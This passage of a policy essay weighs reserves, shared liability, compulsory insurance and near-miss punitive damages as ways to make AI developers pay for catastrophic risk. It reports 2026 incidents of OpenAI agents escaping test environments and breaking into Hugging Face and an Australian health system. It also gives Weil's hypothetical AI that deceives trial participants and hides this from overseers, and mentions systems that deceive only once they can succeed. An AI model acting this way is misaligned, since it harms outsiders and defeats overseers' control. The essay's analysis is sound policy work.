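The historical evidence also suggests that capital is better at absorbing losses from crises than at preventing them. In a study of 17 countries from 1870 onwards, Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found that a banking system's capital ratio did not help predict a crisis, but that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster. Capital might still prevent some crises, because banks may hold more of it in dangerous times, which would hide its effect. The evidence on individual banks is more favourable, as Allen Berger and Christa Bouwman found that American banks with more capital were more likely to survive a banking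 crisis.

The reforms since 2008 are harder to judge. Mendonca and Baily (2026) say in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* that the reforms have clearly worked, and cite a Congressional Research Service analysis showing a sharp fall in American bank failures. In 2010, 157 banks failed, and in 2021 and 2022 none did. But none failed in 2005 or 2006 either, when capital rules were much weaker.

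A bank can meet its capital requirement and still fail, as Silicon Valley Bank did. A few months before its collapse, its capital was about 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far above the minimum. Its bonds had low risk weights because their issuers were very unlikely to default. But the weights did not account for the risk of rising interest rates, and rising rates ruined the bank. Regulators had made a similar mistake before 2008 with the top layers of CDOs. Because these layers had top credit ratings, their risk weight was 20 percent or less, so a bank needed at most $1.60 of capital for every $100 of them it held.

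The rescue of Credit Suisse in March 2023 tested bonds designed to absorb losses. The Swiss government arranged the bank's sale to UBS, and the regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of these bonds. Investors therefore paid a large part of the cost, but the government still promised UBS up to 9 billion francs against further losses. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that wiping out the bonds was unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

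### A reserve that grows with the danger

A July 2026 proposal would require AI developers to hold a reserve whose size depends on how dangerous their models are. It sorts models into three tiers and sets the reserve as a percentage of revenue from tokens, the fragments of text that developers usually charge for.

| Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue | Reserve on $50 billion of revenue |
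|---|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80 percent of its output formally verified | 1 to 3 percent | $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion |
| General, and tested by outsiders | 5 to 10 percent | $2.5 billion to $5 billion |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20 to 35 percent or more | $10 billion to $17.5 billion |

The proposed reserve is inspired by bank capital requirements but works differently. A capital requirement limits how much of its funding a bank can borrow, while the reserve would limit what a developer can do with its money. Anthropic has raised so much by selling shares that a limit on borrowing would probably have little effect on it.

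The reserve wouldn't strain Anthropic's finances either. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $18 billion, an annual rate of $72 billion. Even if the reserve were calculated on all of that revenue, the top rate of 35 percent would require about $25 billion, and the company had roughly $210 billion in cash and short-term investments after its public offering.

A reserve of $10 billion to $17.5 billion would cover 0.2 to 0.35 percent of the damage from a $5 trillion attack. It would at least stop the developer from spending that money before the victims needed it. But it would hardly give the owners more to lose. The money already belongs to them, and they would lose it in a disaster that bankrupted the company whether or not the company had set it aside.

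Any incentive to be careful must therefore come from the difference between the tiers. A developer with $50 billion of revenue would free $12.5 billion by moving from a 35 percent reserve to a 10 percent one. If the reserve earns 5 percentage points less than the developer could earn elsewhere, the move is worth $625 million a year. That would pay for a good deal of safety research, but not for the $27 billion delay considered earlier.

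Someone would also have to put each model in the right tier, using formal proofs, attempts by outsiders to make it misbehave, and tests of its behaviour. The percentage of output that a developer can verify is a poor guide to the chance of a catastrophe, because a single answer could cause one. Revenue is also a poor guide. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in a test that brought in no revenue, so a reserve based on that revenue would have been zero. A developer that gives away its weights may also earn no token revenue when others run the model.

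Some critics doubt that a banking rule suits AI developers, which don't lend money and whose products are feared mainly because they could cost lives. Supporters accept that financial loss isn't the most important kind, but think it may be the only kind policymakers can control. They also expect investors to value a developer less if it must hold a large reserve, which would put pressure on its managers. Their proposal would slow the race between developers but not stop it.

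### Spare capacity in place of capital

Mendonca and Baily think that none of the post-2008 tools transfers directly to AI. A regulator can value a bank's loans and estimate how far that value might fall, but an AI developer depends on training data, model weights and computing power, which have no comparable market price. They suggest keeping the logic of the bank rules but replacing the money with redundancy.

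Regulators would first identify the AI providers, cloud companies and chip makers that the financial system depends on. The AI providers would have to show that they had backup systems and that customers could switch to another provider if theirs failed. Banks would face limits on how much they relied on any one provider, much as existing rules limit how much they can lend to one borrower. Regulators would also test whether financial firms could cope with the failure of a large cloud company, a sudden legal restriction on a leading model, or an interruption in the supply of chips.

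AI providers would pay for backup systems, and banks would pay to keep a second supplier ready. Regulators would have to measure how quickly a bank could switch suppliers and how much business it would lose in the meantime. Both are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, because a bank can test them by switching off its main model during a quiet period.

Mendonca and Baily's proposal is meant to protect the financial system from an interruption, but a second supplier would not help people infected with an engineered virus. A backup might not even prevent an interruption if both models had the same flaw. Mendonca and Baily note that models trained on past data are bad at predicting rare events outside it, and two models with similar training data may fail together.

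Spare capacity could still indirectly make catastrophes less likely. A government will hesitate to shut off a dangerous model if hospitals and banks can't work without it. If they can switch to another model within an hour, shutting off the dangerous one disrupts them much less, and its developer has a weaker claim to a public rescue.

### Making rivals pay what the developer cannot

Friedman proposes shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay all the damages, the other developers would have to pay the rest. Similarly, when an American insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays many of its customers' claims and charges the surviving insurers.

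The scheme could raise far more money than a reserve and would give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety. The developer worth $800 billion, with a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, currently counts $8 billion of the $50 billion expected loss. If three rivals could together pay another $3 trillion, they would count $30 billion, bringing the industry's total to $38 billion.

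But the developer making the decision would still count only $8 billion. If removing the risk cost $20 billion, it would refuse unless its rivals helped or put pressure on it. Each of the three would save $10 billion, so they would gain by paying for the precaution together, though none would pay for it alone. Friedman expects developers to make such agreements, for instance to share safety tools and accept outside audits. He suggests exempting the agreements from antitrust law, which might otherwise treat them as collusion.

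One objection is that a developer will take more risk if its rivals pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make the developer use up everything it has before the rivals owe anything, so its expected loss stays at $8 billion. The scheme would move the rest of the loss from the public, which bears it now, to companies better placed to complain about a reckless competitor.

This answer is convincing as long as the developer pays first. But Friedman also considers starting the rivals' payments earlier, in case the failing developer is close to an important safety discovery or less scrupulous companies would buy its assets. If the rivals paid everything above $400 billion, the developer would count $4 billion instead of $8 billion. Friedman would reduce this problem by treating the rivals' money as a loan and cutting off the developer's access to government grants. Even so, the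 arrangement would resemble a bank rescue at competitors' expense, and any developer could claim to be close to an important discovery.

Deciding how much each company owes is also difficult. Friedman would charge riskier developers more, using measures such as computing power, model size and revenue. These all measure how big a developer is, so a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. Developers could lower their charge by staying small, but not by being safer.

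The money might also disappear when people needed it. If Dean Baker is right that one company's disaster would make investors abandon the others, the rivals would be worth much less than $3 trillion by the time they had to pay. AIG's guarantees had the same weakness in 2008. A careful developer could also go bankrupt because of another company's mistake that it had warned about. The scheme also depends on courts finding someone liable.

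### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

American nuclear power already uses a form of shared liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies wouldn't build reactors without more insurance than they could buy. The act sets up three layers of coverage, according to Trout and colleagues. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the owners of all the country's reactors together cover roughly the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for any damage beyond that, though the law leaves Congress to decide what to pay.

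Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed similar rules for AI developers. Liability for a catastrophe would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer and not, say, the hospital that used its model. Insurers could then concentrate their money on covering one company instead of everyone in the supply chain. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to carry insurance. The rules would also apply to events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but did not.

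Trout argues that a cap on liability, though it appears to favour the developer, changes little if it is set well above what the company has, because the company couldn't pay more than that. The cap also keeps insurance premiums affordable. On this argument, a limit much higher than about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see that as a reason to raise the cap.

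The $200 billion cap is also out of date. Anthropic's cash and short-term investments alone now exceed that amount, and the company was worth about $1.9 trillion in early December. If damages were its only worry, the cap would cut its expected loss from $19 billion to $2 billion for a 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion disaster. To follow Trout's principle, lawmakers would have to set the cap several times higher.

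*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a badly designed law that would require many companies to buy policies of around $100 million covering all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, exclude the worst disasters, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), and little would change.

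Trout would prefer a law that applied only to the few leading developers and only to named catastrophes. Each developer would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that it didn't own. Because no ordinary insurer would want the business, the developers would probably have to set up a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to form a pool.

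The largest developers could afford the premiums. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that annual premiums would be 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter.

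Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, which is only 0.4 percent of a $5 trillion loss. A discount on a $200 million premium wouldn't persuade a developer to accept a delay that cost it billions. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because a developer could not legally operate without insurance. That would make a private insurer something like a licensing authority. Trout acknowledges the worry that private regulation might discourage governments from developing their own expertise, but thinks the two can also support each other.

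#### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers could pass some of the risk to investors by selling catastrophe bonds, as they already do for hurricanes. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a separate account, where it is held in safe assets. They earn the interest on those assets plus a premium. If the named disaster happens, the insurer uses the $1 billion to pay claims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Because the investors put the money in at the start, the insurer doesn't have to rely on them to pay after a disaster.

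The public could also use the price to estimate how likely investors think a loss is. If investors demand a premium of 4 percent a year, they probably think the chance of losing everything that year is below 4 percent, because they also want to be paid for taking the risk. If the premium rose suddenly after a new model came out, the public would learn that investors had become more worried.

But the price can only reflect what investors know, and the developer knows far more about its model than they do. Trout and colleagues think someone would still have to inspect and test the model before a bond could sell. They also point out that this kind of cover is expensive because investors must provide all the money in advance. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of the insurance cover against cyberattacks.

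### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurance creates moral hazard too, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. Trout tries to work out when that happens. Trout's employer, an AI insurance start-up, did not fund the research but would benefit from a legal requirement to buy insurance.

Insurers do the most to prevent losses when they have a lot to lose on one customer. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Specialised insurers and mutuals also have better records than general insurers. The American nuclear insurers' pool employs engineers, inspects power stations and charges more for the ones it judges riskier. It faces little competition, so it doesn't have to worry about making a customer safer and then losing it to a rival.

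Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduced rare, serious accidents, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, but had little effect on frequent small spills or even made them worse. One American study found that drivers who agreed to let their car insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer, although these drivers had been safer to begin with. Other research has linked compulsory car insurance to more road deaths.

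An insurer can also cut its costs without preventing any harm. It pays only when its customer is liable, so it may spend money on lawyers to contest liability instead of engineers to prevent harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who kept damaging findings about an attack hidden, which saves money on the claim but leaves other companies open to the same attack. Strict liability removes part of this temptation. It makes a company liable whether or not it was careless, so hiding evidence of carelessness is less useful.

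Insurers have particular trouble with two kinds of loss that matter for AI. One is deliberate crime, because criminals adapt and may choose victims who have insurance. The other is harm that appears long after the policy ends, as when people who had breathed in asbestos in the 1950s fell ill decades later. An employee who underprices a policy covering such delayed harm can bring in business now and leave the losses to a successor, as the trader could with his $1 billion position. If thieves stole model weights this year and used them in 2035, insurers would face both problems.

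Trout also looks at how well insurers priced four kinds of catastrophe. The results are better evidence of whether insurers could stay in business than of whether they made anyone safer.

Cyber insurers did well on this measure. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of that year's premiums in claims. Losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and then fell. But part of the insurers' profit came from excluding or limiting coverage for the worst disasters.

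Nuclear insurers may have judged the risk of accidents better than the government's experts did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of operation, while a government study had put it at once in 20,000 years. Accident data later showed that the insurers' figure was closer. Premiums usually include something extra for uncertainty, though, so the insurers' true estimate may have been lower than one in 400.

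How well insurers coped with COVID-19 depended on whether they had planned for a pandemic. Life insurers had, and they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not expected long lockdowns, and courts ruled that some of their policies covered the resulting losses. Insurers fared worse with terrorism. Before 2001, American insurers usually included it in ordinary policies at no extra charge, and the 11 September attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

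Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have recognised, even with little data, but not one they haven't thought of. This suggests they could price the risk of engineered viruses and attacks on power grids, which people already discuss at length. But AI's abilities often surprise its own developers, so insurers may fail to anticipate other dangers it creates.

### Setting a price without a record of losses

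All of these arrangements except the spare-capacity rules would need someone to estimate how likely or how large a catastrophe might be.

| Proposal | Who pays | What someone has to measure | Money for a $5 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve set by model risk | The developer | How capable and how well verified each model is | Up to $17.5 billion on $50 billion of revenue |
| Redundancy and stress tests | AI providers and the banks that use them | How quickly customers can switch | None |
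| Shared residual liability | The developer, then its rivals | Each company's share of the industry's risk | Possibly trillions, if the rivals stay solvent |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer through premiums, then insurers | The chance and size of an insured loss | About $20 billion at most |
| Catastrophe bonds | The developer through premiums, then investors | The chance of the loss, and whether it has happened | Probably very little at first |

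Bank regulators can base a mortgage's risk weight on decades of defaults. No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale in question. To be 95 percent confident that a developer's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 percent, regulators would need to observe the developer for about 300 years without a catastrophe. Observing five similar developers at once would still take 60 years. The systems would also have to stay the same throughout. But Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling about every four months, so last year's record comes from much weaker systems.

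A more basic difficulty is that the damage an AI model can do is unrelated to what it cost to build or could sell for. A bank can lose at most $100 on a $100 loan, so a regulator who gets the risk weight wrong still knows the worst case. An AI model has no such limit, so even a perfect valuation of it would not show a regulator how much money to require.

Victims would also need far more than most developers could set aside. A reserve of 10 percent of a $5 trillion loss would be $500 billion, over twice Anthropic's cash and short-term investments after its public offering. Smaller developers would have to close, and only a few of the world's richest companies could continue. A government that wants fewer companies to build dangerous models, as some people do, can restrict them directly rather than present the restriction as a way to compensate victims.

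Supporters of these schemes reply that pricing the risk roughly is better than leaving the price close to zero, as it is now. Trout argues that even if an insurer can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it can charge more to a company that runs larger systems or sells them for riskier uses. Developers would then pay some of the expected cost of harm now, which might slow the race to release new models. This would not by itself encourage safer design, because a careful company and a careless one would pay the same premium if their systems were the same size and sold for the same uses.

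Requiring reserves or insurance rewards a safer design only if the cost to the developer depends on the design, but the assessment doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of revenue should hold a reserve of $5 billion for a safe model or $17.5 billion for a dangerous one, and an assessor picks the right figure 70 percent of the time. The reserve would average $8.75 billion for a safe model and $13.75 billion for a dangerous one. If holding reserves costs 5 percent a year, as assumed earlier, that $5 billion difference would save a developer with the safer design an average of $250 million a year. The saving would be $625 million a year with a perfect assessor and zero on average with one who guessed at random.

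This assumes that the mistakes are accidental. Before 2008, banks built securities to earn the best credit rating, which brought a low risk weight that made them more attractive to hold. AI developers could likewise train a model to do well on the tests used to set the required reserve. A rough price therefore works best when it is new, before developers learn to get around it.

An insurer can also require precautions without knowing the probability of a disaster. Many cyber insurers will not cover a company unless its staff need more than a password to log in. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover an agent that lacked protection against hidden instructions in the web pages it reads. The insurer would still need to know which precautions work.

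## Harm that cannot be undone

Deferred pay, damages and reserves all take effect after a disaster. Bank regulators can rely on them because even a severe banking crisis leaves people alive and courts open. The worst AI disasters might leave no survivors or working courts, in which case the remedies borrowed from banking would largely fail.

### What a later penalty needs

The argument that they fail has three premises:

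1. Clawbacks, damages and reserves act only after the harm.
2. They work only if someone survives to collect, someone remains to pay, and money can repair the loss.
3. The worst AI disasters would fail at least one of these conditions.

If so, the tools would neither compensate the victims of such a disaster nor deter the people who risked it.

The threat of damages can deter harm that money can't repair. Damages for a fatal accident don't bring anyone back, but a company that expects to pay them will still try to prevent accidents. Deterrence fails when nobody will be left to collect damages, or when the company has nothing more to lose.

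| | $5 trillion cyberattack | Pandemic that kills 10 million | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone survive to collect? | Yes | Yes, including relatives of the dead | No |
| Does someone remain to pay? | The developer could pay about 4 percent | The developer could pay about 2 percent | No |
| Can money repair the loss? | Mostly | Only the economic part | No |

After the cyberattack, courts would reopen once the power came back, and money would replace most of what people had lost. But a developer with Anthropic's $210 billion would run out of money long before it had paid $5 trillion in damages.

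The damage from the pandemic would be harder to repair. If each life is valued at $1 million, far less than the $10 million or more that American regulators use, 10 million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion. The developer's $210 billion would cover $21,000 for each death and leave nothing for lost work. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in an essay for Noema that even one million deaths would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance.

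Harm is unrecoverable if afterwards nobody can receive compensation, nobody can pay it, or humanity gets no second attempt. Extinction is the extreme case because it meets all three conditions. The threat of a clawback adds nothing to the threat of dying, since it would take money from someone who could no longer spend it.

Extinction can carry a larger expected loss than a smaller disaster that is far more likely. A 1 percent chance of the $5 trillion attack is an expected loss of $50 billion, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, valued at $1 million each, is an expected loss of $80 billion. Weil goes further in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, claiming that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation, which would mean that the tools fail for most of that harm.

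### How 2008 differed

Some of what people lost in 2008 went to others. When AIG paid out on a guarantee, another firm received the money. Falling house prices ruined some owners but let some younger families buy homes. The work unemployed people could have done was a real loss, and some never found a comparable job. But American output passed its earlier peak by 2011, and employment did in 2014.

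People were also able to learn from the crisis. Investigators could read the failed banks' records and question their executives, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act less than two years after Lehman collapsed. The survivors of a pandemic could investigate and pass reforms too, but extinction would leave nobody to do so. Nor could people judge the risk of extinction from their record of past losses, because that record would never include an extinction, however high the risk was.

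### An executive who would die with everyone else

The bankers of 2008 survived the crisis and kept their bonuses. An AI executive whose product killed everyone would die too, along with her family. She could not avoid this by selling her shares early, changing jobs or buying insurance. This is the biggest difference between the two cases, and it seems to refute the claim that the people who choose the risk bear little of the loss.

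That claim, however, is about how the decision-maker's loss compares with the total. Suppose an executive values his own life at $1 billion when he weighs small risks. He will accept a 1 percent risk of death for anything above $10 million. If 8 billion people face the same risk, and each of their lives is worth only $1 million, the expected loss is

0.01 × 8 billion × $1 million = $80 trillion.

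His stake is one eight-millionth of that. The owners of the $800 billion company in the earlier example bore a far larger share, 16 percent of the expected damage from the cyberattack. If he valued his life at $100 billion instead, he would want $1 billion to take the risk, and the expected loss to everyone would still be 80,000 times that.

Concern for other people could restrain him more than fear of death. If he would give up $1 to save a stranger's life, he should be willing to give up $80 million to avoid a 1 percent risk of killing 8 billion strangers, eight times as much as he would give up to avoid the same risk to himself. Few people reason this way, though, because a danger to a billion people does not feel a thousand times worse than a danger to a million.

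The calculation also holds only for small risks. Someone who takes a 1 percent risk of death for $10 million will probably not take a 25 percent risk for $250 million, or for any sum. Shared fate should therefore strongly deter an executive who thinks that the danger is large and that stopping would reduce it.

The nuclear physicists of 1945 faced a similar choice. Before the first bomb test, some of them worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that three physicists examined the question and found this very unlikely, but their report called "further work on the subject highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, a year after the test. The physicists checked the risk because they would have died too, but they went ahead before they were certain. They were no longer racing Germany,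 which had surrendered two months before the test.

#### When the gamble might be worth taking

An expected loss of $80 trillion is less than one year of the world's output, so a large enough benefit could in principle justify it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from AI, because AI might save humanity from other threats. He calls the highest such risk a person would accept their "Faust parameter."

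Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that the limit cannot apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Aaronson's argument compares building advanced AI with never building it, but a developer more often has to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another six months. That delay would lose only a small part of the benefit.

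An executive may also hope that AI will lengthen his own life. A man with 35 years left loses about four months of expected life by taking a 1 percent risk of immediate death. If he thinks faster medical progress will give him an extra six months, he has a selfish reason to hurry. A child with 80 years left loses nearly ten months from the same risk and has more time to wait for the medicine. So the executive and the child may reasonably disagree about how fast to develop AI, even if everyone shares the risk and the medical benefits.

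### Why they go ahead

The heads of AI developers can hardly claim not to know the risk. Häggström cites Sam Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Häggström suggests that several motives combine: they believe someone else will build the technology anyway, they believe their own company should get there first for humanity's sake, they are confident it can handle the problem, and they face ordinary commercial pressure. He admits that he is speculating about other people's psychology.

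An executive who would die in a disaster her own company caused has a reason to avoid the risk, but her beliefs about rivals can remove most of that reason. Suppose she thinks that if she stops, there is a 90 percent chance that a rival will take the same 1 percent risk. Stopping then lowers her chance of dying only from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If she values her life at $1 billion, stopping is worth $1 million to her, instead of the $10 million it would be worth if no rival took the risk. If she thinks the rival is careless and would run a 2 percent risk, stopping would raise her chance of dying to 1.8 percent, so her wish to stay alive becomes a reason to continue.

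Every executive can believe that their company is the safest and should go first, but they cannot all be right. Häggström writes that OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and that the founders of Anthropic and xAI later distrusted OpenAI. The prospect of dying does not correct a mistaken belief of this kind, just as the prospect of losing a fortune did not correct the banks' belief that their CDOs were safe.

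Some evidence suggests that people at AI developers would prefer to slow down together. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the means to slow AI progress across the industry. The statement did not ask any company to slow down now, so signing it required little sacrifice. Experts say that no company can credibly slow down alone, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). An agreement would also need inspectors, because on the $1 billion valuation, an executive who could secretly break the agreement for more than $10 million would gain by doing so, even though she might die.

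### Nobody asked the passengers

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a drawbridge as it starts to rise. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try, and they sensibly refuse. He would die in the crash too, but that does not entitle him to jump without asking. Häggström writes that AI developers have asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

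If asking everyone for consent meant that each person could veto a project, nobody could build anything that affected many people. If it meant that a majority could approve the project, some people would face the risk without having agreed to it. Häggström therefore thinks medical informed consent does not fit and wants democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. As of August 2025, he saw no sign of such elections.

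Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that 80 percent of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. That suggests they have not agreed to the present pace, but it does not show what risk they would accept, and Americans cannot agree on behalf of everyone else. The public did not consent to the banks' risks before 2008 either, but it could at least vote after the crisis.

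### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts act before a catastrophe by punishing a developer for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The penalty would reflect the catastrophe that might have happened, and the developer would pay it while it still had money and the people a catastrophe might kill were still alive.

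In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug causes $100,000 of damage to each of 100 participants, so the developer owes them $10 million. If the jury also finds that using such a deceptive system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. The developer would owe this too, as punitive damages of $20 million for each participant.

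Weil would not divide the money equally in every case. A developer might prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely, so he would give more weight to injuries whose prevention would also prevent the catastrophe. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

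Here *S* is one victim's punitive damages, *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, and *C*ₚ/*C*ₜ is the victim's share of the ordinary damages. *E*ₚ measures how closely the catastrophe risk follows the risk of this injury, and *E*ₐ is the average for all the injuries. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the catastrophe risk by only 10 percent.

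Suppose that half of the $10 million of harm came from the system's deception, with an *E* of 1, and half from a simple dosing error, with an *E* of 0.2. The average *E* is 0.6. The deceived patients would get about $1.67 billion of the $2 billion and the others about $0.33 billion, which would show the developer that deception was the more expensive fault.

#### When the near miss may never come

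A catastrophe may happen without a near miss first. If the chance of a near miss beforehand is only 10 percent, a developer deciding whether to release the system will count a $2 billion penalty as $200 million. The penalty would have to be $20 billion for the developer to count it as $2 billion. Weil's formula seems to correct for this by dividing by the ordinary harm that the developer should have *expected*. But when he explains how to estimate that figure, he uses the harm that actually occurred, which removes the correction.

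In general, the penalty has to equal the expected loss the developer can ignore, divided by the chance of a near miss. The table applies this formula to the $800 billion developer and assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of each disaster.

| Disaster | Expected loss the developer can ignore | Penalty if a near miss has a 10 percent chance | Penalty if it has a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion cyberattack | $4.2 billion | $42 billion | $420 billion |
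| Pandemic with 10 million deaths | $9.2 billion | $92 billion | $920 billion |
| Human extinction | $8 trillion | $80 trillion | $800 trillion |

The developer could probably pay $42 billion or $92 billion. The larger penalties would bankrupt or nearly bankrupt it, making it judgment-proof again, this time before any catastrophe had happened.

Near-miss damages can still deal with very small risks of extinction. Weil's example is a one-in-a-million chance, which Häggström calculates is equivalent to 8,000 deaths on average, though he is wary of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. At $1 million a life, that is $8 billion, and the penalty would have to be $80 billion if the near miss had a 10 percent chance of happening. But Amodei's estimate of the danger from AI as a whole is at least 100,000 times higher than one in a million, which is too large a risk for any penalty to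 reflect.

#### Objections to near-miss damages

Weil acknowledges that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that they dislike awards many times larger than the harm. His example would require an award of 200 times the harm. Courts or legislatures could change these rules, but they have not done so. He also concedes, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that developers might eliminate the warning signs without much reducing the risk of catastrophe. A system that has learned not to deceive anyone until it can do so successfully would produce no near misses.

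Thomas, a law student at Harvard, objects that the law would have to define a near miss and set the damages in advance, through statutes that soon go out of date or court decisions that take years. Weil replies that a statute could settle the rules before the first case, since behaviour changes when people expect to pay. Weil seems right about the definition. Aviation regulators have long defined near misses between aircraft, and a law could cover any AI agent that breaks into an outside computer system without permission.

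The size of the penalty is much harder to settle. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot yet list the catastrophes that AI might cause, let alone give each a probability. It suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and a team of insurance underwriters estimate the losses. American insurers already do something like this for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them what they would lose if a radioactive car bomb went off at a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such estimates would give a jury a better starting point than a guess, but two honest experts could still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction, and the penalty would differ by as much.

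Weil answers that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, if only implicitly. That is true of deciding whether to act at all, but a rule requiring developers to test their models before release does not need an estimate accurate enough to calculate what a developer owes.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

In 2026 several AI agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems, without causing a catastrophe. Near-miss damages are meant for events like these, so what the companies paid is useful evidence of the incentives they face now.

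The best-known case is the July intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue. Weil's scheme would normally need a victim willing to go to court, and a company in the same industry may have good reasons to stay on friendly terms with OpenAI.

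A public interest law group did sue in September (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California's attorney general followed on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count differently, and the profits could be worth far more. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking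 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Suppose a jury found that the July test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. (This number is invented.) Weil's basic rule would add $500 million in punitive damages, 1,250 times the $400,000.

In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public statistics in Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. One of its executives apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026). The prime minister said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges (*OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, Associated Press,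 2026). OpenAI said the agent had not reached any personal health records.

The companies are therefore known to have paid outsiders very little over these incidents so far. OpenAI did spend staff time and money on lawyers, its reputation suffered, and it shut down the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. By contrast, Anthropic's settlement for copying pirated books cost it $1.5 billion. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) says a court approved the settlement on 20 July. Copyright law lets authors claim damages within a fixed range for each work without proving what they lost. There is no comparable range of damages for cases where an agent breaks into someone else's computers and does little harm.

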